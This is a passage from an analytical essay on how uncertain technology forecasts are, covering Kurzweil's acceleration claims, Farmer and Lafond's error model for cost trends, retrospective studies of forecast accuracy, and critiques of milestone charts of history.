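If a tenfold error about the brain and a 10 percent error in growth are both typical and independent, their effects on the date combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives an uncertainty of about 3.7 years for the 2023 date and 4.6 years for the 2049 date, so uncertainty about the date grows only slightly. But the growth error alone would make the forecast of computing power about five times too high in 2023 and almost fifty times too high in 2049. The date when a thousand dollars will buy a given amount of computing is therefore nearly as certain for the later milestone as for the earlier one, while the amount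 it will buy in 2049 is much less certain than the amount in 2023.

These numbers depend on the size of the assumed errors. If the brain's requirements are uncertain by a factor of a thousand and growth by only 2 percent, the later date is more precise. Kurzweil's defense of his dates is strongest under those conditions, but he never shows that they hold.

### Random events that come faster and faster

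Kurzweil also describes acceleration in terms of events. He says that the time between major changes of method halves every decade. Imagine that salient events arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average of one a year to begin with, and that the rate doubles every ten years. After t years, the expected number of events is

(10 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/10) − 1).

After 50 years, the expected total is about 447 events, and the rate has reached 32 a year. The standard deviation of such a random count is the square root of its expected value, or about 21 events here. At 32 events a year, 21 events take about eight months, which is the uncertainty that chance alone adds to the date of the 447th event.

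A mistake about the doubling period does far more damage. If the rate really doubles every eight years, the 447th event comes in the middle of year 42, and if it doubles every twelve years, the event comes around year 57. For an early event the balance is the other way round:

| | 10th event | 447th event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wait | 7.6 years | 50 years |
| Typical error from luck | 1.9 years | 0.7 years |
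| Wait if the rate doubles every 8 years | 7.2 years | 42.5 years |
| Wait if the rate doubles every 12 years | 7.9 years | 57 years |

Uncertainty about the doubling period also affects a forecast of the total number of events by year 50 more than chance does. Chance alone would leave the total between about 405 and 490 in 95% of cases. The expected total is 867 if the doubling period is eight years and 294 if it is twelve.

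A two-year error in the doubling period becomes less plausible the longer the forecaster has been counting events. Twenty years of records would contain about 43 events. If the forecaster has to estimate both the starting rate and the doubling period from them, one standard error either way covers doubling periods from about 7 to 17 years. After 40 years and 216 events, the same range narrows to 9 to 11 years. This is a point in favor of precise dates, because faster change produces more data about its speed. But this argument holds only if the events follow one pattern for the whole period and everyone agrees on what counts as an event.

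Such counts are sensitive to the doubling period. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whom a journal asked to review *The Singularity Is Near*, writes that the exponential pattern implies more milestone events in 2025 than in the entire twentieth century. For a steadily doubling rate, that is true only if the doubling period is a little over seven years or shorter. With Kurzweil's period of ten years, 2025 would have about two-fifths as many milestones as the whole century.

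### Shocks that hit everything at once

In this example, the events are independent, so early and late arrivals cancel out and the random errors nearly disappear. But real inventions depend on some of the same suppliers and investors, and a war or a shortage of money can delay hundreds of projects in the same year.

Suppose that common causes like these typically make all events 20 percent more or less frequent than expected. The standard deviation of the count after 50 years is then

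√(447 + (0.2 × 447)²) ≈ 92 events,

instead of 21, and the date of the 447th event is uncertain by nearly three years instead of eight months. Waiting for an even busier period does not help. As events become more frequent, the part that comes from individual luck keeps shrinking, but the shared part stays at nearly three years.

If computing stops improving for three years and then resumes its old pattern, every later date slips by three years. The loss in computing per dollar is greater when change is faster. On Kurzweil's curve, a three-year delay reduces computing per dollar by a factor of 2.5 in 1950, about 10 in 2023 and about 22 in 2049.

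Kurzweil would probably reply that technology would recover the lost progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he treats recessions, including the Great Depression, as a fairly weak cycle on top of exponential growth, and says that the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without them. If technology does this too, a shock that passes before the threshold is reached doesn't change the date. But Farmer and Lafond found that a model in which shocks to technology costs accumulate gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods, than one in which costs return to a fixed trend. Their result doesn't rule out a rebound from a particular recession, but that possibility is a poor reason to leave shocks out of a prediction interval.

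The case for precise dates is good when the uncertainty is about a fixed multiple, such as the computing power of the brain, or when the outcome depends on many small, unrelated chance events, but it is weak when the uncertainty is about the growth rate or a cause of delay that many projects share. If growth levels off before reaching the threshold, the event never happens and the error can be unlimited. The case for wider intervals is strongest for forecasts of the state of technology at a given date, because every kind of delay causes a larger error as growth speeds up.

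### The number of discoveries and what they are

The discussion so far has treated events as interchangeable, but most people care which one comes next. Lübbe borrows the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that we cannot know now what we will only know later, because then we would already know it. Lübbe says that the more a society's way of life depends on future knowledge, the less anyone can predict its future, even in principle.

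The argument is persuasive about the content of discoveries, but people may still be able to predict how many there will be and how they will affect the price of a computer. Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's moves against an amateur can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Similarly, Kurzweil forecasts the price of computing without knowing which invention will lower it.

Trends are harder to forecast when the content of a discovery changes them. Cook (2015), in *Looking ten years ahead*, quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought economic forecasts were useful for up to about ten years. After that, Dyson argued, changes in the rules of the game usually make the forecast quantities irrelevant. These changes come from human cleverness or stupidity, and "neither cleverness nor stupidity are predictable." Moore's forecast of components per circuit would have been of little use if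 people had stopped building computers out of circuits. A forecast of the price per calculation would still be useful after that change, but not after a discovery that made the number of calculations unimportant.

An event can also require a discovery that the trend doesn't measure. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress by "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress by insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Video game publishers, for example, often announce release dates that are too early, but they are rarely absurdly wrong, even though the work is creative. Armstrong and Sotala regard Moore's law as perhaps the extreme case of grind, in which the efforts of many engineers average out. Predictions of insights need much larger margins of error, particularly when nobody knows what the missing idea is.

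Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close, but they had no curve they could use to estimate the year.

This distinction limits the idea that fast growth makes errors matter less to the forecast date. If human-level AI needs a thousand times more computing than expected, ten more doublings will supply it. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, no number of doublings can be calculated, so the growth rate can't give a date. More computing may help people find the idea sooner by letting them try more things, but a forecaster then needs an argument about how much sooner. Armstrong and Sotala point out that many forecasts of the form "Moore's law, hence AI" don't show that grind is enough.

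They conclude that there are strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" of any forecast of when AI will arrive. Their main evidence is a collection of 95 forecasts. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years and looked much like those of non-experts. About a third of the expert forecasts put AI 16 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. This is good evidence that people who name a date for AI should be less sure of it, but not much evidence about acceleration, because the same disagreement could have arisen under steady progress.

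### Measuring foresight in change instead of years

Perhaps the horizon of a forecast should be measured in doublings of computing rather than in years. Suppose people can foresee the next ten doublings about equally well at any time. On Kurzweil's curve, ten doublings take about eleven years from 2000 and less than seven from 2045. Forecasters in 2045 would see fewer years ahead, but on this view they would be no worse at forecasting, because the same changes would arrive sooner.

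Under this idea, both sides can be right. Suppose forecasters can always estimate the distance to an event ten doublings away to within three doublings. As growth speeds up, three doublings take fewer months, so the estimated date becomes more precise. But the pessimists are describing forecasts for a date ten years away, and those ten years now include more than ten doublings, which is further than forecasters can foresee well.

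If the rate of change doubles every decade, then thirty years from now, about 20 months will bring as much change as the next ten years. If the number of new ideas is what makes a forecast useless, Dyson's ten-year limit would then be far too long for later forecasters. If the limit instead depends on things that don't speed up, such as the timing of elections or the length of a generation's working life, it might stay at about ten years.

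Many plans do depend on calendar time. Lübbe recalls how planners in the late 1960s designed a new university in Dortmund as a compact campus outside the city, with a central area where people would run into one another. After they had spent the first 120 million marks, expert opinion changed, and the fashionable plan was to put university institutes into empty lots in the city. Construction doesn't get faster when expert opinion changes more quickly. People who have to build something, train for a profession or save for retirement must still plan years ahead, and if more changes each year, they have more change to foresee.

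Forecasters could make up for some of this if they get better computers along with everybody else, because they could then analyze more in a month. To forecast as well as before, they would need their own capacity to grow at least as fast as the activity they are trying to predict, and an unaided person's capacity would not. Dividing the work among more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because developments affect one another. Ten technologies can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred can interact in 4,950. Some rules of thumb would probably fail too, because people learned them when change was slower.

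A forecaster must also decide what to count. Doublings of computing per dollar can be measured, but their effect on people's lives may vary a great deal, and the tenth doubling may matter less than the first or far more. Salient events are closer to what people want to know about, but someone has to decide which events are salient. A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by giving two ranges, one for the year in which computing reaches a stated level and one for the level it will have reached in a stated year. With the tenfold and 10 percent errors assumed earlier, Kurzweil could have given the year as "2049, give or take five years". For the level, the growth error alone would have required a range from about a fiftieth of his figure to fifty times as much.

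## How large are the errors when real technology trends are extrapolated?

Farmer and Lafond tested trend forecasts thousands of times by going back to a past year, extending the trend using only the data available then, and comparing the result with what happened. Their results suggest that a forecaster with ten years of data can easily misjudge a growth rate by almost 20 percent, and that the resulting errors in dates are larger on the late side than on the early side.

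### Fifty-three falling costs

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Most are industrial chemicals, but the list also includes transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk and Japanese beer. Each technology's record of costs or prices covers between 8 and 79 years.

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. They dropped others, including crude oil, which showed no clear trend, and nuclear power, which had become more expensive. This makes their test easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster in 1960 would not have known which technologies would meet that criterion. They mention that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three.

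Their model is a random walk with drift, the same kind as the example in Hyndsight. Each year, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock, which has a standard deviation of K and a lasting effect.

To test the model, they took each past year in turn, estimated μ from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

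### Why the error has two parts

The average of m yearly changes in log cost is the last log cost minus the first, divided by m, because the values in between cancel out. If the model is right, monthly prices would therefore give no better an estimate of the growth rate than yearly prices over the same period, and only a longer record would improve it.

In the model, the squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, given earlier as K² × (τ + τ²/m), has two sources. The first is the future shocks, which are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The second is the error in the estimate of μ. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m, and the same error recurs in every year of the forecast, which multiplies the variance by τ².

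To combine the errors for all 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond had to put them on a common scale. The price of milk typically strays about 2 percent a year from its trend, while the log cost of DNA sequencing has a K of 0.83, so a 30 percent error would be very large for milk but small for sequencing. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow one known distribution, whatever the technology or horizon. This let them test the model on thousands of errors, even though most of the individual records are too short to test it on their own.

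### How well the formula fitted

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their revised model, 63 percent of each year's surprise carries over into the next year's change. For long forecasts from long records, this increases the typical error by about 38 percent. With that correction, the model matched the growth of the errors and their distribution.

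They chose 63 percent because it fitted the forecast errors best. Estimating the carryover directly from the cost records gave an average of only about 25 percent, which did not fit the distribution of errors. The higher figure may therefore also be making up for something else, such as trends that change over time.

Farmer and Lafond's estimates of the growth rate kept improving as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons, but they found no statistically significant bias up to 11 years ahead and had less data beyond that.

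### What the model says about solar panels

Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar panels in 2030. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10 percent a year, with a K of 0.15. If the trend continued, the price would be about $0.15. Their formula gives a 95 percent prediction interval from about $0.02 to $1.13, and a 5 percent chance that panels would be more expensive in 2030 than in 2013.

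That is a very wide interval for a 17-year forecast based on 33 years of steady decline. It covers the price in a given year, but they also asked when solar panels would become cheaper than an imaginary competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and never improved. The trend lines cross in 2024. If the competitor's price stays exactly constant, their formula gives a 10 percent chance that solar is cheaper in 2018, a 50 percent chance in 2024, and a 90 percent chance only around 2045. The range extends six years before the middle date and 21 years after it.

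### From prices to dates

The same model can show how much a date is likely to vary. Suppose now that μ is the yearly increase in the logarithm of what a dollar buys, and L is the logarithm of the improvement still needed. On average, the technology first reaches the threshold after L/μ years, just as it would without random shocks. By then, the shocks have typically moved it K√(L/μ) above or below its trend. The trend rises by μ each year, so dividing this distance by μ converts it to years. Squaring the result gives the variance of the date,

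LK²/μ³.

(Both formulas are exact when the technology improves continuously, and close approximations when it improves in yearly steps.)

Suppose a technology's growth rate is 0.35 on this scale, or 42 percent a year, which doubles its performance about every two years. With a K of 0.2, performance improves by 16 to 73 percent in about two-thirds of years. A thousandfold improvement takes 19.7 years on average, and chance alone gives the date a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

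Estimating the growth rate from ten years of data gives a standard error of 0.2/√10, or 0.063, which is 18 percent of the growth rate. That is a second source of error, of 3.6 years. The two errors are independent, so they combine to 4.4 years.

| Improvement needed | Average wait | Spread from chance | Spread from the estimated growth rate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
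| 1,000-fold | 19.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 39.5 years | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 8.0 years |

Chance affects the forecast date of a near event more than error in the estimated growth rate does. The effect of that error grows in proportion to the time until the event, and for distant events it matters more than chance.

A standard deviation makes the uncertainty in the date look more symmetrical than it is. Doubling the growth rate would bring the thousandfold improvement forward by 10 years, while halving the rate would delay it by 20. The improvement takes 14.5 years if the true growth rate is two standard errors above the estimate, and 31 years if it is two below. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for correlated shocks, the 95 percent range is about 12 to 42 years.

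The problem is worse when growth is slow compared with the noise. Suppose a forecaster has only ten years of data on a technology like solar panels, with a growth rate of 0.10 and a K of 0.15, and wants to know when the price will fall to a tenth of its present level. The best estimate is 23 years, but growth rates within two standard errors of the estimate give waits from 12 years to about 450. The average wait is not a useful forecast here, because a few scenarios with almost no growth dominate it. The median date and a range are more informative.

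All these ranges assume the threshold is right and growth is exponential, so they cover only part of the uncertainty in a forecast such as Kurzweil's.

### Are faster technologies less predictable?

Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks bears directly on whether uncertainty rises with the rate of change. The straight line they fitted to the 53 technologies is approximately

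K = 0.02 + 0.76 × growth rate.

On this line, a technology with a growth rate of 0.05 has a K of 0.058, and one with a growth rate of 0.5 has a K of 0.40. For an event expected in 20 years, the standard deviation of the date due to chance is 5.2 years for the slow technology and 3.6 years for the fast one, so growing ten times as fast reduces it by only about a third. The typical error in the level after 20 years rises from a factor of 1.3 for the slow technology to a factor of 6 for the fast one.

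This supports the view that fast change makes the state of technology harder to predict, but not the dates. But most of the evidence about fast technologies comes from five cases: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 technologies all have growth rates of about 0.12 or less. The five also differ a great deal. Transistors improved slightly faster than memory chips, but had a K of 0.24, compared with 0.38 for memory chips.

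The comparison is also between different technologies, so it does not show what happens when one technology speeds up. Farmer and Lafond had not expected the relationship and offer two possible explanations. Faster improvement may amplify fluctuations, in which case an accelerating technology should become noisier. Or investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, so that technologies with larger potential gains are also riskier. In that case, a technology might speed up without becoming less predictable.

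### Does it help to count production instead of years?

Many engineers think that costs fall because people gain experience, not because time passes. In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making airplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled, a relationship now called an experience curve, or Wright's law. If they are right, forecasts based on total production should be more accurate than forecasts based on the calendar.

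Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared experience curves with simple time trends on 51 of the 53 technologies. They gave the experience curves an advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production, but the curves were only slightly more accurate. The two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

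Their explanation is that production of most of these goods grew roughly exponentially. If total production grows by a steady percentage each year, and cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of that total, then cost also falls by a steady percentage each year. Adding up production over many years also smooths out fluctuations. When production grows by 10 percent a year, growth in total production has only about a twentieth of the variance of growth in yearly production. The data therefore contain few periods in which experience and time moved differently, which a forecaster would need to tell the two laws apart.

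An earlier study, *Forecasting Technological Innovation* (2012), found that forecasts using production were better than those using time. Lafond and colleagues also found an advantage, but only a small one. They warn that their data come from experience curves other researchers had already published, which probably makes the sample unrepresentative. Forecasters still use both methods widely, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends.

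The choice between a time trend and Wright's law, which ties price to total production, matters more when production growth speeds up or slows down. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, the price of solar panels fell by about 23 percent with each doubling of total production. At that rate, a tenfold price cut requires nearly nine doublings, which takes 19 years if total production keeps growing at its past rate and 38 years if it grows half as fast. A time trend fitted to past prices would give the same date in both cases. But Wright's law might have cause and effect partly reversed, since lower prices also increase sales. If so, building more panels would bring the date forward by less than Wright's law predicts.

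### How dated forecasts have turned out

Price trends are a relatively easy test because forecasters do not have to predict what event a price will bring about. Researchers have also checked published forecasts of particular inventions and events, where a forecaster can be wrong about both how fast technology improves and what an event requires.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened and the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast horizon, which is three years for a ten-year forecast and six for a 20-year one. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones. The misses were as likely to be early as late. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting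 whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

The same research program produced a larger report for the US Defense Department in 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would come true.

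A later study did not find the steep drop beyond ten years. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, using the same 30 percent rule:

| Forecast horizon | Successful | Forecasts checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 47 |
| 11 to 20 years | 33% | 128 |
| More than 20 years | 36% | 260 |

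The technology forecasts had a 37 percent success rate, so the wider range of subjects does not explain the difference from the earlier result. Because the allowed error grows with the horizon, the flat success rate in the table suggests that distant dates are less precise than near ones, with errors in years growing roughly in proportion to the horizon. Farmer and Lafond's formula predicts this pattern when most of the error comes from the estimated growth rate. If most of it came from yearly shocks, errors would grow more slowly than the horizon, and long forecasts would succeed more often than short ones under this rule.

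In Mullins's study, 48 percent of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16 percent of those based on expert opinion. But half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report, and all of the expert forecasts in that comparison came from one 1964 RAND study, so the gap may be due as much to those two documents as to the methods.

By comparison, the thousandfold example with ten years of data would have about a 70 percent chance of success under the 30 percent rule, even with correlated shocks. Published trend forecasts succeeded less often. The comparison is rough because those forecasts covered subjects as different as spacecraft and city populations, but their lower success rate is unsurprising, since forecasters can also choose the wrong curve or misjudge what an event requires.

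It is hard to draw firmer conclusions from such studies. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's work, points out in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Comparing them with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, would help, but the data for this are often missing. Fye and colleagues and Mullins used random guesses for comparison, which Open Philanthropy did not find convincing.

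Kott and Perconti report a much better record. They collected 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a novel by an Army intelligence officer, and asked ten Army scientists to score them from 0 to 1. The average was 0.76. But the scientists gave full credit if a working system existed anywhere by 2020, even if it had arrived many years before. They were scoring state forecasts ("this will exist by 2020"), which are much easier to get right than forecasts of the year of arrival. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifiers such as "if research succeeds" from the forecasts, which probably lowered the scores.

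In their results, forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found a similar gap in a list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but fewer than half of those in other fields were. Albright attributes this to the long-running trends toward cheaper and more powerful computers, which were already visible in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not tell why from their data.

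Some of the fastest-changing technologies have had the most accurate forecasts, even though their costs fluctuate more. One likely reason is that when a technology improves quickly, an invention that needs more than forecasters assumed is only a few years late, and it may still arrive by the predicted date. But these success rates cover only inventions that somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count military technologies that appeared without a forecast, although they consider missing a technology just as serious as making a wrong prediction. The success rates are therefore little evidence against Lübbe's worry that faster change brings more developments that nobody foresaw.

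## Does the history of life and technology show a law of acceleration?

Kurzweil claims that evolution and then technology have been speeding up since life began, and he relies on this claim to extend his computing forecasts beyond any one technology. He bases it on lists of important events, which are harder to check than a record of solar panel prices. These lists are weak evidence because people tend to choose events in a way that makes history seem to accelerate toward their own time.

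### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls toward the present, so the more recent the event, the sooner another followed.

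Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to suit his argument, so he added a chart that combines fifteen lists of events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists give different dates for the same events, which makes the line thicker, but the trend is the same.

The first chart stops about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that extending a line on this kind of chart is invalid, and that he meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He said a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

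He is right that a logarithmic scale of "years ago" never reaches today, let alone 2045. But then the countdown gives no date, and as Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, the title still suggests that the present is special.

The line also fits poorly with Kurzweil's estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the gap between events is proportional to their age, the rate doubles whenever the age halves. Starting 10,000 years ago, that doubling took 5,000 years. It took ten years only when starting 20 years ago, so the line matches Kurzweil's estimate only at that point.

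### How to draw the line in any year

Suppose someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, so that each is a tenth as old as the one before. The gaps are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90. Each gap is 90 percent of the age of the earlier event, and on logarithmic axes the points form a perfect straight line. The fraction does not have to be a tenth. If each event is r times as old as the one before, with r less than 1, then

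gap = (1 − r) × age, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − r),

which is a straight line with the same slope for every r. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, gives a derivation of this kind. The actual speed of change does not appear anywhere in it.

The same method works for a list drawn up in 1800:

| Event | Years before 1800 | Years to the next event | Gap as a share of age |
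|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, about 3200 BC | 5,000 | 3,676 | 74% |
| End of the western Roman Empire, 476 | 1,324 | 974 | 74% |
| Printing press, about 1450 | 350 | 237 | 68% |
| Newton's *Principia*, 1687 | 113 | 89 | 79% |
| Watt's steam engine in commercial use, 1776 | 24 | 20 | 83% |
| Smallpox vaccine, 1796 | 4 | | |

These are all respectable choices, and they point to a singularity in 1800. The writer Kevin Kelly makes this argument in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, where he imagines Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in that year. (Franklin had died in 1790, but any of his surviving friends could have done it.)

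People can favor recent events without being dishonest. According to the blog post, someone today might reduce the sixteenth century to "the Reformation" but insist that the twentieth include radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet. Someone living in 1600 would have listed just as many world-changing events from the century before.

Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, had a similar suspicion. In an afterthought to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he recalls a woman telling him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wonders whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years, and whether there has been any large-scale acceleration.

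The list also follows the human line of descent, with mammals, primates and humans as milestones, because humans made it. The biologist PZ Myers has objected that the ancestors of cows passed through similar branching points, which nobody treats as progress toward cows.

Whether history appears to accelerate also depends on where one starts counting. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic evolution as slowing down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. A chart of years before the present hides this slowdown, because the first second of the universe and its first million years are almost equally long ago. Kurzweil accounts for the slowdown with a separate law of increasing chaos, so his law of acceleration covers only part of history.

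### Do the lists agree independently?

Kurzweil's best reply to the selection objection is that many authors independently produced the same pattern. This would be strong evidence if they had selected items in different ways. But they all lived in the same era and wrote for human readers, so we should expect their lists to agree even if selection produced the pattern.

Kurzweil's fifteen lists were not all independent. Modis says in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil's data came from two of Modis's own articles, which used fourteen lists. One consisted of Modis's own guesses. Another came from the biochemist Paul Boyer without dates, which Modis added. The other twelve lists heavily influenced both, and one of those twelve was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list, which Kurzweil added, was the average of thirteen of the others.

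Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, and it shows how an author's choice of scale can determine the result. Sagan fitted the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which a day represents about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, notes that Sagan seems to have filled the calendar slot by slot. The dates Modis prints support this. From the first worms to the first hominids, Sagan's fourteen gaps average 41 million years, or one calendar day. From the first Sumerian dynasties to the present, his ten gaps average 480 years, or about one second. There is no acceleration within either stretch, but it appears when he switches from counting days to counting seconds.

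The *Britannica* list, which has no calendar to distort it, also has a long stretch without acceleration. Between the arrival of plants on land 420 million years ago and the extinction of the dinosaurs, the gaps between events are 50, 10, 20, 60, 50, 30, 60 and 74 million years. If anything, they get longer. The large changes in spacing come before this stretch, when fossils are scarce, and after it, when the list covers the ice age and modern humans.

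Modis combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones. Most of the lists covered only part of history, and specialists in each part had recorded it at their own level of detail. Combining a list of animals with a list of civilizations produces acceleration even if the dates in each list are evenly spaced. Modis then grouped the dates into intervals that grew longer toward the past, each chosen to contain one cluster of dates.

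The resulting milestones closely resemble those in the demonstration above. From the Big Bang to the mid-twentieth century, each is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next. Some of that regularity comes from the grouping. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* re-analyzes the series of events in Kurzweil's book mathematically, but a better curve cannot correct for how the events were chosen.

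The pace of change has still increased. People invent things faster than natural selection produces new organs, and a modern laboratory can do in a week what nobody could do in 1700. But the charts do not measure by how much the pace has increased, or show that a single law connects the speeds of evolution and technology.

### Measuring complexity by the gaps

Kurzweil writes that the quantities growing exponentially in these charts are order and complexity. Modis had tried to measure complexity from the milestones, using the definition

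importance = increase in complexity × time until the next milestone.

He then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important, so the increase in complexity at each one is a constant divided by the length of the gap that follows. If the gap after one milestone is half as long as the gap after another, the increase in complexity is twice as large.

Modis did not observe complexity separately from the dates. If milestones become less important as the gaps between them shrink, as when the Internet matters less than the origin of life, complexity could be rising by the same amount at each milestone. Modis defends his assumption that the milestones are equally important by saying that he included only the greatest events, which should be roughly comparable. This is a reasonable starting point, but the whole result depends on it. Kurzweil pointed out that complexity sometimes fell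 while the gaps were shrinking, as in mass extinctions. Modis answered that it had always recovered by the next milestone.

Modis also criticizes Kurzweil for not estimating uncertainties. Kurzweil reports R², a measure of how closely points follow a fitted line, but Modis shows that R² can be perfect even when the line is clearly wrong. Modis's own estimates are better but incomplete. He took the error in each milestone from the spread of dates in its cluster, but milestones from the last hundred years had only one date each, so he gave them the average error. These recent milestones matter most for a forecast. One of them combines nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA, the Second World War and Sputnik. It comes 56 years before the Internet (1995) if dated to 1939, but 38 years before if dated to 1957.

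Modis fitted two curves to his milestones. The exponential curve, which assumes that acceleration continues, put the next milestone about 13 years after the Internet and later ones at ever shorter intervals. The other curve assumes that acceleration is about to end, and it put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none had appeared, while the other curve still predicted one around 2033.

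This is evidence against the exponential curve, but it depends on what Modis chose to count as a milestone. A forecaster who counted Facebook might have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), he counts AI as a milestone that has already happened, as important as the Internet, and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 27 years after the Internet, about halfway between his two original forecasts. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), he still expects the rise in novelty to slow soon.

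### Innovations per person

The blog post on the selection objection mentions population growth as a simpler explanation for the acceleration of the last two thousand years. The physicist Jonathan Huebner measured innovation relative to population and found that it had slowed down.

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, compared a model in which technology advances exponentially without limit with one in which it approaches an economic limit, and found that the second fitted better. Huebner estimated that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873, that technology had reached 85 percent of its limit, and that it would reach 90 percent in 2018 and 95 percent in 2038. According to Reason (2005), Huebner used a list of 7,200 innovations since the end of the Dark Ages and US patents from 1790 to 1999. Patents per person peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and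 then recovered to 75 percent of the peak.

Huebner found a decline even though people tend to remember recent events best, which should have raised the recent figures. But historians may need decades to recognize which recent inventions matter, in which case a list would include too few of them. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Huebner's figures correlate strongly, at 0.865, with numbers that the political scientist Charles Murray had collected for another purpose. That makes it less likely that one unusual source produced the decline, though two Western reference works may have the same gaps. The institute also warns that patent laws changed a great deal over the period.

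The main weakness of Huebner's innovation rate is that it divides by the whole world's population. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argues that the people who produce innovations are a shrinking share of that population, so the rate could fall even if each of them were as inventive as before. Later data support the idea that innovation is unevenly spread. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, collected innovations from Wikipedia articles and used language models to record when and where each occurred. For much of history, one continent or a few countries produced more than half of them.

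Huebner's rate also differs from Kurzweil's because it counts innovations per person rather than in total. American patents per person fell by a quarter between 1915 and 1999, but the population nearly tripled, so the total doubled. Kurzweil needs the total to keep accelerating, which could happen if the number of researchers grew fast enough, even if each one achieved less. An essay published by the OECD finds broad agreement that this is roughly what happened. Steady proportional gains, such as the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, have tended to require more and more research effort. The growth may therefore depend on whether governments and companies keep paying for more researchers, which no law of evolution guarantees.

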